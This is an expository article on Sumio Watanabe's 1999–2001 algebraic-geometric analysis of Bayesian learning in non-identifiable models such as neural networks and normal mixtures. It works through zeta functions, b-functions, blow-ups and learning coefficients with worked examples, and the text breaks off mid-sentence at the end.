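# Sumio Watanabe's early algebraic analysis of non-identifiable learning machines, 1999–2001

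## Why classical statistics fails when parameters cannot be identified

Between 1999 and 2001 Sumio Watanabe, then an associate professor at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, published a series of papers on how fast a Bayesian learner's predictions improve as data accumulate. The papers deal with models in which many different parameter values describe the same probability distribution, such as neural networks and mixtures of normal distributions. Standard large-sample theory cannot be used to calculate the rate of improvement for these models because its central approximation is not valid for them. Watanabe used algebraic geometry instead, and the field that grew out of this work is now called singular learning theory.

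Watanabe's curriculum vitae lists a first degree in physics, a master's in mathematical science and a job at the company Ricoh before a doctorate in engineering in 1993. The physics shows in the vocabulary: the main quantity in the papers is at once a "stochastic complexity" and a "free energy". There are six papers, and they overlap a good deal:

- *Algebraic analysis for neural network learning*, at the IEEE conference on Systems, Man, and Cybernetics, Tokyo, 1999
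- *Mathematical Foundation for Redundant Statistical Estimation*, at the ISCIE symposium on stochastic systems, Yokohama, November 1999 (printed in 2000)
- *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation*, at the Algorithmic Learning Theory conference (ALT'99), Tokyo, 6–8 December 1999
- *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines*, at NIPS 1999, the neural network conference now called NeurIPS (printed in 2000)
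- *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities*, at NIPS 2000
- *Algebraic Analysis for Nonidentifiable Learning Machines*, in the journal Neural Computation, 2001, at 35 pages the longest of the six

### Definitions

A learning machine, or model, is a family of probability distributions p(x|w), one for each value of a parameter w with d components. The data X₁, …, Xₙ are independent draws from a true distribution q(x). We assume for now that p(x|w) equals q(x) for at least one value of w.

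A Bayesian learner starts from a prior φ(w), a probability density over the parameters. After n observations, the posterior density of w is proportional to φ(w) times the likelihood p(X₁|w)···p(Xₙ|w). The learner predicts the next observation with p(x|Xⁿ), the average of p(x|w) over the posterior, rather than with a single parameter.

The Kullback distance from the truth to the distribution at w is

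H(w) = ∫ q(x) log( q(x) / p(x|w) ) dx.

It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when p(x|w) is the true distribution. The true parameters are therefore the zeros of H. When there is more than one, the model is non-identifiable. The generalization error G(n) is the Kullback distance from q to the prediction p(x|Xⁿ), averaged over all the samples of size n that q might have produced. (The NIPS 1999 paper writes K(n) for it.)

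The last definition is the stochastic complexity. Let

Zₙ = ∫ φ(w) · p(X₁|w)/q(X₁) ··· p(Xₙ|w)/q(Xₙ) dw

and let F(n) be the average of −log Zₙ over samples. Without the q's in the denominators Zₙ would be the marginal likelihood, the probability density that model and prior together give to the data. Dividing by them subtracts the entropy of q, which no model can influence. In the NIPS 2000 paper Watanabe leaves the entropy in, so formulas there carry an extra term.

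F(n) matters because of a short identity, which Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, derives from the definition of the prediction. Written out as a fraction, p(Xₙ₊₁|Xⁿ) has the marginal likelihood of n+1 observations on top and that of the first n below. Divide by q(Xₙ₊₁) and this becomes

p(Xₙ₊₁|Xⁿ) / q(Xₙ₊₁) = Zₙ₊₁ / Zₙ.

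Take minus the logarithm of both sides and average over all n+1 observations. The left side turns into G(n), and the right side gives

G(n) = F(n+1) − F(n).

The generalization error G(n) is the increase in the stochastic complexity F(n) when one more observation arrives. Since F(0) = 0, F(n) is the sum of the errors G(0) through G(n−1). If the errors shrink like c/n, F(n) grows like c log n. The converse doesn't always hold, because a formula for F(n) that is right up to a bounded error constrains only the running total, and single values of G(n) could still fluctuate around the trend. Watanabe therefore stated in 1999 only that if the learning curve G(n) has an asymptotic expansion, it must be the one that follows from F(n).

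### The classical answer

Watanabe calls a case regular if exactly one parameter w₀ gives the true distribution and the Fisher information matrix I is invertible at w₀. He calls every other case singular. Each entry of I is the average product of the derivatives of log p(x|w) with respect to a pair of components of w, so the matrix measures how sharply the distribution changes as w moves.

H has its minimum, zero, at w₀. Its first derivatives vanish there and its matrix of second derivatives is I, so close to w₀

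H(w) ≈ ½ (w − w₀)ᵀ I (w − w₀).

Because I is invertible, this quadratic form rises in every direction, and the parameters with H(w) below some small ε fill an ellipsoid around w₀.

The likelihood of the data is a product of n factors, so apart from sampling noise the posterior weight of w falls off like exp(−nH(w)). Parameters more than a few multiples of 1/√n from w₀ contribute very little to the posterior. The prior is practically constant over so small a region, and the noise mainly moves the centre of the peak from w₀ to the maximum likelihood estimate ŵ, the parameter that gives the data the highest probability. The posterior is then close to a Gaussian with centre ŵ and covariance matrix (nI)⁻¹.

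What remains is a Gaussian integral. Up to a random factor that stays bounded in probability,

Zₙ ≈ φ(w₀) · (2π/n)^(d/2) / √(det I).

Each of the d directions contributes one factor 1/√n, the width of the posterior in that direction. Minus the logarithm of this is (d/2) log n plus terms that stay bounded, and the identity for G(n) does the rest:

F(n) = (d/2) log n + O(1),  G(n) ≈ d/(2n).

With ten parameters and a thousand observations, the expected error is about 0.005, and doubling the data halves it. The formula for G(n) depends only on n and the number of parameters. The parameters' roles in the model and the shape of the true distribution affect only the bounded part of F.

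The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) comes from the same integral. For a given data set, minus the log marginal likelihood equals minus the log-likelihood at ŵ, plus a penalty of (d/2) log n, plus bounded terms. If all candidate models start out equally probable, the model with the smallest value is the most probable given the data. Schwarz proposed this rule in 1978. It discards superfluous parameters because, in a regular model, one parameter too many raises the maximum log-likelihood only by a random amount that does not grow with n, while the penalty rises by ½ log n and eventually outweighs it.

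### Two models with a cross

Take a neural network with a single hidden unit, y = a·tanh(bx) + noise, where the noise is standard normal and the parameter is w = (a, b). Let the true function be zero, so that y is nothing but noise. For normal noise of variance one the Kullback distance is half the mean squared difference between the two functions:

H(a, b) = ½ a² E(tanh²(bx)) ≈ ½ a²b² E(x²) for small b.

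This is zero for any b if a = 0, because the hidden unit then has no effect on the output, and for any a if b = 0, because tanh(0) = 0. The set of true parameters is therefore the two coordinate axes, all points where ab = 0.

The same cross appears in a mixture of two normal distributions, (1−a)N(0,1) + aN(b,1), when the true distribution is N(0,1). The ratio of the model's density to the true density is 1 + a(exp(bx − b²/2) − 1). To leading order, H is half the mean square of the term after the 1, or ½a²(exp(b²) − 1), which is about ½a²b² near the crossing. The true parameters again satisfy ab = 0, which means that either the second component has no weight or it coincides with the first. Since a is a proportion and cannot be negative, the arm with b = 0 and a < 0 falls outside the parameter space, but the other three arms and the point where they meet remain.

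In both models the quadratic approximation of H fails, and so does everything after it in the classical argument. For the network, the only non-zero entry of the Fisher matrix I at a point (a, 0) is a²E(x²), in the b direction. At (0, b) it is E(tanh²(bx)), in the a direction. At the origin all four entries are zero, and the Taylor series of H begins with a fourth-order term. The determinant of I is zero along the whole cross, so the formula for Zₙ divides by zero. The set where H(w) < ε is a four-armed star between hyperbolas, which no ellipsoid resembles. The identity G(n) = F(n+1) − F(n) still holds because its derivation used neither a unique true parameter nor an invertible matrix, so Watanabe could still study the learning curve through F(n).

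Having several true parameters does not by itself make classical statistics fail. If the true function is a₀tanh(b₀x) with a₀ and b₀ not zero, both (a₀, b₀) and (−a₀, −b₀) produce it. The Fisher matrix is invertible at both points, the posterior has two Gaussian peaks instead of one, and F(n) changes only by a bounded amount. A smooth line of true parameters does not cause failure either. In the model y = (a+b)x + noise with a true slope of zero, every point with a + b = 0 is a true parameter, but substituting c = a + b gives a regular model with one parameter.

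No smooth change of coordinates in the plane straightens a cross. One can try to treat an arm as if it were a smooth line. At a distance |a| from the centre, the posterior across the arm b = 0 is roughly Gaussian, with a width proportional to 1/(|a|√n). Adding up these widths along the arm means integrating 1/|a|, and that integral diverges at the crossing. The crossing point, the singularity, needs a treatment of its own. (The coefficient of log n for the cross turns out to be 1/2 instead of d/2 = 1, with a log log n correction that a smooth line does not produce.)

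### Why not delete the redundant parameters?

If the true function is zero, the network needs no hidden units, and the model without them is regular. But deleting the right units requires knowing the size of the true network, which is usually what the analyst wants to find out. When comparing K hidden units with K+1, the most important case is the one in which K units are enough. In his NIPS 2000 paper, Watanabe states that the Fisher matrix of a three-layer perceptron (a network with one hidden layer) is singular if and only if the parameter represents a function that fewer hidden units could realize. The derivation of BIC therefore fails for the larger model in this case, although people use BIC to make such comparisons.

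Classical statistics can also fail when the truth is only close to the singular set. Let the true function be a₀tanh(b₀x) with a₀ = b₀ = 0.1 and inputs of mean square one. Its Kullback distance from the zero function is about 0.00005. Multiplied by the number of observations n, this reaches 1 only at n = 20,000. With fewer observations, the posterior still stretches along the arms of the cross, although the problem is formally regular. Watanabe notes that nearly redundant states are the norm in applications, because people use networks that are large for the amount of data they have. In the 2024 review, Watanabe adds that in deep learning the matrix of second derivatives near a trained parameter generally has a rank far below the number of parameters.

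Another approach is to exclude the region that causes the problem, for instance by requiring the mixing proportion a, or the distance b between the components, to be larger than some fixed ε. Statisticians had tried conditions of this kind on mixtures. One such separation condition excludes by assumption the possibility under test, and Dacunha-Castelle and Gassiat (1995) called it "highly unsatisfactory" in *Testing in locally conic models, and application to mixture models*, which appeared in print in 1997.

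### What others knew before 1999

Statisticians already knew of this failure from mixture models, but they studied maximum likelihood, not Bayesian prediction. They usually analyzed the log-likelihood ratio, which is the difference between the log-likelihood at ŵ and that at the true distribution. In a regular model, this difference converges in distribution to half a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom. Hartigan showed in 1985 that it grows without bound when one fits a mixture of two normals to data from a single normal, and conjectured that it grows at the rate log log n. According to Fukumizu's *Likelihood Ratio of Unidentifiable Models and Multilayer Neural Networks*, Bickel and Chernoff (1993) and Liu and Shao (2001) settled the conjecture.

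Hartigan's argument starts by holding b fixed and fitting only a. This is a regular problem, and it yields half the square of a roughly standard normal variable, or zero if the variable is negative. Each value of b yields its own such variable. For large b and b′, the correlation between their variables is about exp(−(b−b′)²/2), so values of b that lie far apart yield almost independent variables. Fitting b as well means taking the largest of all these variables. The largest of m independent standard normals is about √(2 log m), and there is no limit to m if b can be arbitrarily large.

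Dacunha-Castelle and Gassiat studied the crossing by computing the Fisher information separately in each direction for a mixture like the one above. In the normal case, their formulas give exp(b²) − 1 for a when b is fixed, and a² for b when a is fixed. Both shrink to zero towards the crossing, so the variances of the corresponding estimates have no upper bound, and the joint maximum likelihood estimates of a and b do not converge. To deal with this, Dacunha-Castelle and Gassiat changed coordinates, using one number for the distance from the truth and another parameter for the direction, so that the model looks like a cone with its tip at the truth. The estimated distance can still converge to zero at the usual rate of 1/√n, but the estimated direction generally does not converge. If the set of directions is not too rich, the likelihood ratio has a limit, which is the supremum over all directions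 of half the squared positive part of a Gaussian process. Hartigan's case violates this condition because b is unbounded.

For neural networks, Hagiwara, Toda and Usui addressed the problem in a 1993 conference paper on using AIC, Akaike's information criterion, to choose the structure of a layered network. AIC penalizes the log-likelihood by d instead of (d/2) log n, but its derivation rests on the same Gaussian approximation. In *Generalization Error of Linear Neural Networks in Unidentifiable Cases*, Fukumizu (1999) studied three-layer networks with linear hidden units, whose generalization error is more tractable. In a regular model, maximum likelihood has an expected error of about d/(2n), the same as Bayesian prediction. Fukumizu found that the maximum likelihood error is larger in the unidentifiable cases, by an amount that depends on the rank of the target function.

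This paper directly follows Watanabe's in the ALT'99 proceedings. It shows that redundant parameters make maximum likelihood do worse than the classical formula predicts, whereas Watanabe's result implies that a Bayesian learner does at least as well as the formula to leading order. He proved that the coefficient of log n in F(n) is at most d/2 when the prior is positive everywhere. The formula is for a regular model with the same number of parameters, and a smaller model that contains the true distribution would do better still.

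Watanabe had been working on the problem for some years by then. A four-page symposium paper from 1995 was titled *A generalized bayesian framework for neural networks with singular fisher information matrices*. In 2000, Watanabe cited a 1998 journal article on layered models for the result that the posterior converges to a distribution quite unlike the normal. The NIPS 1999 paper also cites that article for a polynomial that can replace H near the worst singular point of a network with two tanh units.

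## How a zeta function gives the learning curve

The coefficient 1/2 for the cross, and the log log n correction that comes with it, are one case of a theorem that Watanabe proved in the NIPS 1999 paper. For a large class of singular models,

F(n) = λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O(1),

where the learning coefficient λ is a positive rational number and its multiplicity m is a positive integer. A regular model has λ = d/2 and m = 1, which gives back the classical formula.

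Both numbers come from the zeta function of the model,

J(z) = ∫ H(w)^z φ(w) dw.

The integral converges for every complex number z with a positive real part. For other z it may diverge, but a formula for J can still be defined there. For example, if H = w² with w uniform on [0,1], then J(z) = ∫ w^(2z) dw = 1/(2z+1). The integral diverges when the real part of z is −1/2 or less, but 1/(2z+1) is defined everywhere except at z = −1/2. A function that grows like 1/(z+λ)^m near z = −λ has a pole of order m there. Watanabe proved that J extends to the whole complex plane in this way, that all its poles are negative rational numbers, and that the largest is −λ, with order m.

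For the cross, H = a²b², with a uniform prior on the square [0,1]², the integral splits into two copies of the one above:

J(z) = ∫ a^(2z) da · ∫ b^(2z) db = 1/(2z+1)².

The only pole is at −1/2 and its order is 2. So λ = 1/2, m = 2, and F(n) = ½ log n − log log n + O(1). (The constant factor in the network's ½a²b²E(x²) affects only the bounded term.)

The theorem has three assumptions besides a true distribution that lies inside the model:

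- The prior is infinitely differentiable and is zero outside a bounded region.
- The log-ratio log(q(x)/p(x|w)) is continuous in x and analytic in w, meaning that it equals its own Taylor series near every parameter. Tanh units satisfy this. Units with a kink, such as the ReLU, do not.
- The radius within which that Taylor series converges does not shrink to zero as x varies. This is automatic if the data come from a bounded region.

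A uniform prior on a square is discontinuous at the edges, so it violates the first assumption. Watanabe remarks that the upper bound on F(n) holds without that assumption, and *Singularities in Learning Theory* (Watanabe, 2006) fully covers priors with sharp edges.

### From a random integral to a fixed one

Let Hₙ(w) be the average of log(q(Xᵢ)/p(Xᵢ|w)) over the n observations. Then Zₙ = ∫ exp(−nHₙ(w)) φ(w) dw, and F(n) is the average of −log Zₙ. The trouble is that Hₙ is random. Its average over samples is H, so a natural substitute for F(n) is

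F₀(n) = −log ∫ exp(−nH(w)) φ(w) dw.

Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithm, shows that F(n) can't exceed F₀(n). Let ρ be the probability density proportional to exp(−nH)φ. Then Zₙ equals exp(−F₀(n)) times the ρ-average of exp(−n(Hₙ−H)). The logarithm of that average is at least the ρ-average of −n(Hₙ−H), which averages to zero over samples. Hence F(n) ≤ F₀(n), and bounding F(n) from above only requires estimating one ordinary integral.

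### The b-function

For the cross, J(z) has an explicit formula. For a general H nobody can write one down, and it isn't obvious that J extends to the left at all. Here Watanabe uses a result from algebraic analysis, which he credits to Sato, Bernstein, Björk and Kashiwara. For any analytic H there are a differential operator D and a polynomial b(z), the b-function, such that

D H^(z+1) = b(z) H^z,

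and the zeros of b are negative rational numbers. With H = w², D is the second derivative: differentiating w^(2z+2) twice gives (2z+2)(2z+1)w^(2z), so b(z) = (2z+2)(2z+1).

Now replace H^z in the definition of J by D H^(z+1)/b(z), and integrate by parts to move the derivatives onto the prior:

J(z) = (1/b(z)) ∫ H(w)^(z+1) D*φ(w) dw,

where D* is what D becomes after the integration by parts. This is where the smoothness of the prior matters, since there are no boundary terms if φ fades smoothly to zero. The new integral contains H^(z+1) instead of H^z and therefore converges one unit further to the left. Repeating the step extends J to the whole plane. Division by b(z) is the only thing that can create a pole, so every pole is a zero of b, possibly shifted left by a whole number, and is therefore a negative rational.

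For the cross, two derivatives in a and two in b give b(z) = (2z+2)²(2z+1)², and the double zero at −1/2 is the pole found above. In the abstract of the first 1999 paper, Watanabe describes λ and m as determined by a zero of this polynomial and its multiplicity. The zeros of the b-function are only candidates, however, and the largest need not be a pole of J. For the regular case H = a²+b²+c², the Laplace operator gives b(z) = (2z+2)(2z+3), with zeros at −1 and −3/2. The correct value is λ = d/2 = 3/2, because at z = −1 the integral on the right vanishes and cancels the zero of b, so J has no pole there.

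### The state density

What connects the poles of J to the size of F₀(n) is a third function, the state density v(t). It is the density of the number H(w) when w comes from the prior: v(t)dt is the prior probability that H(w) lies between t and t+dt. Sorting the parameters by their value of H turns both integrals over w into integrals over t:

J(z) = ∫ t^z v(t) dt,  exp(−F₀(n)) = ∫ exp(−nt) v(t) dt.

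The first is a Mellin transform and the second is a Laplace transform. Watanabe inverts the first to get v from J, then substitutes v into the second.

The inversion matches each pole to a term in v. Since

∫₀¹ t^z · t^(λ−1) (−log t)^(m−1) dt = (m−1)!/(z+λ)^m,

a pole of order m at −λ corresponds to a term proportional to t^(λ−1)(−log t)^(m−1). The largest pole has the smallest exponent and dominates as t goes to zero. In the Laplace integral, substitute s = nt. The power t^(λ−1)dt contributes a factor n^(−λ), and −log t becomes log n − log s, which is close to log n for the values of s that matter. So the integral is approximately a constant times n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1). Minus its logarithm is λ log n − (m−1) log log n plus a constant, as the theorem requires.

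Watanabe writes v(t) with a Dirac delta function, which is not a function in the ordinary sense. *Evidence bounds in singular models* (2020) gives a derivation without it by splitting the prior into the ordinary density of the Kullback distance and the distribution of the parameters at a given distance.

λ also has a direct meaning in terms of volume. Integrating v from 0 to ε shows that the prior probability of H(w) < ε shrinks like ε^λ(−log ε)^(m−1). In a regular model it shrinks like ε^(d/2). In this sense 2λ is an effective number of parameters, and Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, calls λ a generalized dimension. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), it lies strictly below d/2 whenever the true parameters form a curve or a surface instead of isolated points.

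For the cross everything can be computed exactly. H < t means ab < √t, and the part of the unit square where this holds has area

√t (1 − ½ log t).

Its derivative is v(t) = ¼ t^(−1/2)(−log t), the form expected from a double pole at −1/2. At t = 0.0001 the area is about 0.056. For the regular function H = a²+b² with the same prior, the region is a quarter disc of area πt/4, or about 0.000079 at the same t. A parameter drawn from the prior is therefore about 700 times more likely to be this close to the truth in the singular case.

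The difference carries over to F(n). At n = 10,000, the growing terms are ½ log n − log log n ≈ 2.4 for the cross and log n ≈ 9.2 for the regular function. With bounded terms included, F₀(10,000) is about 3.0 for the cross and 9.5 for the regular function. Using ½ log n alone for the cross would give 4.6, a poor approximation.

The arm-by-arm calculation, which diverged at the crossing, can also give the extra logarithm. The posterior width 1/(a√n) can't exceed the side of the square, so the integral of 1/a should stop near a = 1/√n. The integral then equals ½ log n instead of infinity, and the total is proportional to (log n)/√n, which agrees with λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

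### Controlling the fluctuations

So far there is only an upper bound. For the lower bound, Watanabe measures how far the random Hₙ strays from H, relative to the square root of H:

A = sup over w of √n |Hₙ(w) − H(w)| / √H(w).

By this definition nHₙ ≥ nH − A√(nH). A product of two numbers is at most half the sum of their squares, so nHₙ ≥ ½nH − ½A². Putting this into the integral for Zₙ and averaging gives F(n) ≥ F₀(n/2) − ½E(A²). If E(A²) has a bound that doesn't depend on n, then

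F₀(n/2) − C ≤ F(n) ≤ F₀(n),

which is how Watanabe puts it in the NIPS 2000 paper, apart from the entropy term. Replacing n by n/2 changes log n only by log 2, so the two sides have the same growing terms and the theorem follows.

The bound on E(A²) is hard to prove because the ratio in A is 0/0 at the true parameters. In the one-unit tanh network, the log-ratio is −y·a·tanh(bx) + ½a²tanh²(bx). Both terms contain the factor ab, and so does √H, so ab cancels and the ratio stays finite. In general, Watanabe uses the Taylor series to write the log-ratio near a true parameter as a finite sum of products gⱼ(w)fⱼ(x,w), where the gⱼ vanish at that parameter and the fⱼ do not. The numerator of A is then at most √(Σgⱼ²) times the fluctuations of the fⱼ, and H is at least a constant times Σgⱼ², so √(Σgⱼ²) cancels in the same way.

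To bound H from below, the appendix of the 1999 paper uses the inequality log x ≥ ½(log x)² − x + 1 for all x > 0, which is false for x < 1. The proof instead needs log x + 1/x − 1 ≥ c(log x)², where x = q/p and c is some positive constant. This holds as long as q/p stays bounded, for instance when the data come from a bounded region. In the 2024 review, Watanabe assumes the conclusion, that the mean square of the log-ratio is at most a constant times its mean. When the true distribution lies outside a singular model, this condition can fail, and the free energy then behaves differently.

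### What the prior must satisfy

The assumption on the prior turned out to be too weak. *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (Watanabe, 2007) gives a pathological example in which the prior is proportional to exp(−1/|w|²) near a single true parameter at the origin. This function is infinitely differentiable, so it meets the 1999 condition, but it and all its derivatives are zero at the origin. With this prior, the errors may not shrink in proportion to 1/n.

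The example also contradicts the 1999 theorem as stated. In one dimension with H = w², the integrand of exp(−F₀(n)) is exp(−nw² − 1/w²). The sum nw² + 1/w² is smallest at w² = 1/√n, where it equals 2√n, so F₀(n) grows like 2√n, faster than any multiple of log n. J(z) has no poles because the prior suppresses every negative power of w.

In 2007 Watanabe added a mild condition that rules out such infinitely flat zeros: the prior must be a positive smooth function times a non-negative analytic one. *Asymptotic Model Selection for Naive Bayesian Networks* (Rusakov and Geiger, 2013), first presented in 2002, uses an equally safe condition in a local version of the theorem based on Watanabe's 2001 journal article. This version covers the integral of exp(−nf) over a small box around one minimum of f, where f and the prior are both analytic and the prior is non-zero at that minimum. Rusakov and Geiger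 also cite the first example in Watanabe's article, which recovers λ = d/2 and m = 1 for a single non-degenerate minimum.

### From F(n) to G(n), and to a single sample

Taking the difference F(n+1) − F(n) term by term suggests the learning curve

G(n) ≈ λ/n − (m−1)/(n log n).

In 1999 and 2000, Watanabe assumed that G(n) has an asymptotic expansion, and this condition can't be dropped. If the remainder in F(n) were (−1)ⁿλ/(2n), it would tend to zero, but G(n) would alternate between roughly 0 and 2λ/n. The condition is easy to overlook. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) sketches a derivation of G(n) = λ/n + o(1/n) by subtracting two values of an expansion whose error is o(log n), which gives the correct result but doesn't prove it.

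KAKEN's *2000 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report* on Watanabe's government grant lists a rigorous derivation of the prediction error, using the theory of empirical processes, as a task for the following year. By 2006 he had a theorem that n times the average generalization error converges to λ, with the proof in a Japanese book published that year. The 2007 paper contains a proof in English, and *A Limit Theorem in Singular Regression Problem* (Watanabe, 2009) proves the counterpart for regression. If the posterior uses the true noise variance σ², half the mean squared prediction error in regression exceeds its noise floor by about λσ²/n.

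The proof needs more than a bound on the ratio in A. It needs a limit, and near a true parameter the ratio generally has none, because its value depends on the direction of approach. Resolution of singularities removes this obstacle. In the new coordinates H becomes a product of powers, the log-ratio is divisible by √H, and the quotient defines a random function ξₙ that converges to a Gaussian process ξ. The rescaled distance t = nH then has a posterior density proportional, in the limit, to

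t^(λ−1) exp(−t + √t ξ).

Without the noise ξ, this would be a gamma distribution with mean λ, and a typical parameter from the posterior would have a Kullback distance of about λ/n. Noise in the data raises the error, and averaging the predictions over the posterior lowers it. Watanabe shows in the 2022 review that the two effects have the same expected size, so they cancel and the average error is λ/n + o(1/n).

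The other restriction, that F(n) is an average over samples, matters for model selection, where the analyst has a single data set. The inequality for A in the 1999 proof also gives an upper bound, nHₙ ≤ (3/2)nH + ½A², so for each sample −log Zₙ lies between F₀(n/2) − ½A² and F₀(3n/2) + ½A². Since E(A²) is bounded, the formula holds for a single sample up to a random term that is bounded in probability. In 2006 Watanabe stated a sharper version, in which the remainder converges in distribution and its average also converges.

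These later theorems do not settle the second term of the learning curve, (m−1)/(n log n), because their o(1/n) remainder absorbs it. The term is smaller than 1/n by a factor that grows only like log n, so it is not negligible at ordinary sample sizes. For the cross at n = 10,000, the conditional formula gives an error of 0.000039, while λ/n alone gives 0.00005.

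## Calculating the learning coefficient by resolving singularities

The zeta function of the cross splits into one integral per parameter because a²b² is a product. The zeta function does not split this way even for the regular function H = a² + b², but a change of variables called a blow-up turns H into a product.

### Blow-ups and the recipe for λ

Substitute a = u and b = uv. Then

a² + b² = u²(1 + v²),

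and the area element da db becomes |u| du dv. The factor 1 + v² is never zero, so it changes neither λ nor m. What remains is the integral of |u|^(2z+1), which has its pole at z = −1. So λ = 1, the correct value d/2 for two parameters. With d parameters the same substitution gives u² times a positive function, the Jacobian is |u|^(d−1), and λ = d/2.

The new variable v is the slope of the line from the origin to the point (a, b). The blow-up replaces the origin with the line u = 0, which has one point for every slope. Curves that cross at the origin in different directions meet this line at different points, so they no longer cross there. The vertical direction has no finite slope, so it is covered by a second set of coordinates (a second chart) in which a and b exchange roles.

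One blow-up is often not enough. Fadinger-Held and Windisch (2026), in *Estimation of Calculation Errors and Resolution of Singularities*, work through the cusp a² = b³, a curve with a sharp point at the origin. The first blow-up makes the curve smooth but leaves it tangent to the new line, so the function is still not a product of powers near the point where they touch. Two more blow-ups make it one.

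Hironaka's theorem of 1964 guarantees that some finite sequence of blow-ups always succeeds. In every chart of the result,

H = α(u) · u₁^k₁ ··· u_d^k_d,  |Jacobian| × prior = β(u) · |u₁^h₁ ··· u_d^h_d|,

where α and β are positive. The integral for J(z) then splits into integrals of |uᵢ|^(kᵢz+hᵢ), and each of these has its first pole at −(hᵢ+1)/kᵢ. The charts all contribute positive amounts, so the largest pole of one cannot cancel against another. This gives the recipe in the NIPS 1999 paper:

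λ = the smallest (hᵢ+1)/kᵢ over all coordinates and all charts,

and m is the largest number of coordinates that reach this minimum together in one chart. Coordinates with kᵢ = 0 produce no pole. A large kᵢ means that H is very flat near uᵢ = 0, and a large hᵢ means that there is little prior probability there. λ is small where H is flat and the prior probability is not.

For H = (a² − b³)², one of the final charts in the resolution of the cusp gives H as u¹²v⁴ times a positive function, with Jacobian |u⁴v|. The candidates for λ in this chart are 5/12 and 2/4. No other chart gives a smaller value, so λ = 5/12.

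### Two tanh units

The worked example in the 1999 paper is the network a·tanh(bx) + c·tanh(dx) with a true function of zero. (Here d is a weight. There are four parameters, so the classical coefficient would be 2.) Its Taylor series in x is

(ab + cd)x − ⅓(ab³ + cd³)x³ + …

All later coefficients are combinations of the first two. For example,

ab⁵ + cd⁵ = (b² + d²)(ab³ + cd³) − b²d²(ab + cd).

Near the origin, H therefore lies between two constant multiples of

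H₀ = (ab + cd)² + (ab³ + cd³)²,

and constant multiples affect neither λ nor m. H₀ is zero if ab = cd = 0, when neither unit contributes anything. It is also zero if the units cancel, with b = d and a = −c, or b = −d and a = c. Together these are six planes in four-dimensional space, all passing through the origin.

Watanabe resolves the origin with the substitution

a = x, b = y³w − yzw, c = zwx, d = y,

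where x, y, z and w are now simply the new coordinates. Inserting it gives ab + cd = xy³w, and ab³ + cd³ has the same factor, so

H₀ = x²y⁶w² · [1 + (z + w²(y² − z)³)²].

The Jacobian has size |xy³w|, and the bracket is at least 1.

| Coordinate | Power k in H₀ | Power h in the Jacobian | (h+1)/k |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| y | 6 | 3 | 2/3 |
| w | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| z | 0 | 0 | no pole |

The minimum is λ = 2/3, and only y reaches it, so m = 1. The error is therefore about 2/(3n), a third of the classical 2/n.

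The paper gives the substitution without its steps, but they are easy to reconstruct. Blowing up a = c = 0 gives c = ac′, so ab + cd = a(b + c′d). With b′ = b + c′d, three blow-ups in b′ and d give b′ = d³w, and a last one gives c′ = zw. The Jacobians multiply to ad³w, as in the table.

The paper shows only this chart, which proves λ ≤ 2/3, but another chart could contain a smaller candidate. Two rules close this gap. If H is a sum of two functions of separate parameters, their λ's add and m = m₁ + m₂ − 1, as Watanabe notes in the NIPS 2000 paper. If H is a product of two such functions, λ is the smaller of their two values, as Hirose (2023) explains in *Blow-up Algorithm for Sum-of-Products Polynomials and Real Log Canonical Thresholds*.

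By symmetry it is enough to consider |c| ≤ |a|, where c = ac′ and c′ lies between −1 and 1. In terms of b′, the sum b³ + c′d³ equals c′(1 − c′²)d³ plus a multiple of b′. So H₀ is comparable to

a² · [b′² + c′²(1 − c′²)²d⁶].

The term b′² has λ = 1/2, and the smallest candidate in the other term is 1/6, from d⁶. The bracket therefore has λ = 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. The factor a², with its Jacobian |a|, gives the larger value 1. This covers every chart and confirms that λ = 2/3 with m = 1.

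Almost every point of the plane b = d = 0 has λ = 2/3, because the factor a² did not affect the minimum. The origin, which Watanabe names as the singularity with the smallest λ, has this same value. The set of true parameters is smooth at most of these points, but λ is still below 1 because H rises only like a sixth power in one direction away from the plane. If H rose quadratically in both directions, λ would be 1.

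A general formula agrees. Aoyagi (2019), in *Learning Coefficient of Vandermonde Matrix-Type Singularities in Model Selection*, quotes an exact result for tanh networks with one input. For one output, K hidden units and a true function of zero, it simplifies to

λ = (k² + k + K)/(4k + 2),

where k is the largest whole number with k² ≤ K. The multiplicity is 2 if K = k² and 1 otherwise. One unit gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2, the values for the cross, and two units give 2/3. A hundred units give λ = 5, although the network has 200 parameters and d/2 = 100.

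Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, explains such values with a shopping rule. For this network, the budget is K, and the shop has one item at each of the prices 1, 3, 5 and so on, which are the orders of the terms in the Taylor series of tanh. A customer buys up to K items, cheapest first, and may buy a fraction of an item. The number bought is 2λ. With a budget of 2, the customer buys the first item and a third of the second, so 2λ = 4/3. With a budget of 100, the customer buys the first ten items, which cost exactly 100, so 2λ = 10. For networks with several inputs, a version of the rule gives an upper bound.

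### Upper bounds without a full resolution

For any model, λ ≤ d/2 if the prior is positive near some true parameter w₀ in the interior of the parameter space. H has its minimum, zero, at w₀, so H(w) ≤ γ|w − w₀|² nearby for some constant γ. The region where H < ε then contains a ball of radius √(ε/γ), whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). Since the prior probability of this region shrinks like ε^λ, up to logarithmic factors, λ cannot exceed d/2.

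The 1999 paper states this inequality correctly. The theorem in the NIPS 2000 paper is also correct, but its proof sketch reverses the inequality by referring to a positive definite quadratic form "which is smaller than H(w)". That would prove λ ≥ d/2, and no such form exists at a singularity like the crossing.

Watanabe also shows in the NIPS 2000 paper that a partial resolution is useful, because every candidate from a single chart is an upper bound for λ. One example is a three-layer perceptron with M inputs, N outputs and K hidden units, each with a bias, where the true function is zero. One blow-up gives all KN output weights a common factor α. The output is then proportional to α, so H is α² times another function. The Jacobian is α^(KN−1), which makes KN/2 a candidate. The same blow-up applied to the K(M+1) input weights and biases gives K(M+1)/2 as another candidate.

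If the true function needs K₀ of the hidden units, one can bound H by a constant times the sum of two errors, one from the K₀ units and one from the rest. The K₀ units contribute at most half their number of parameters, and the addition rule gives

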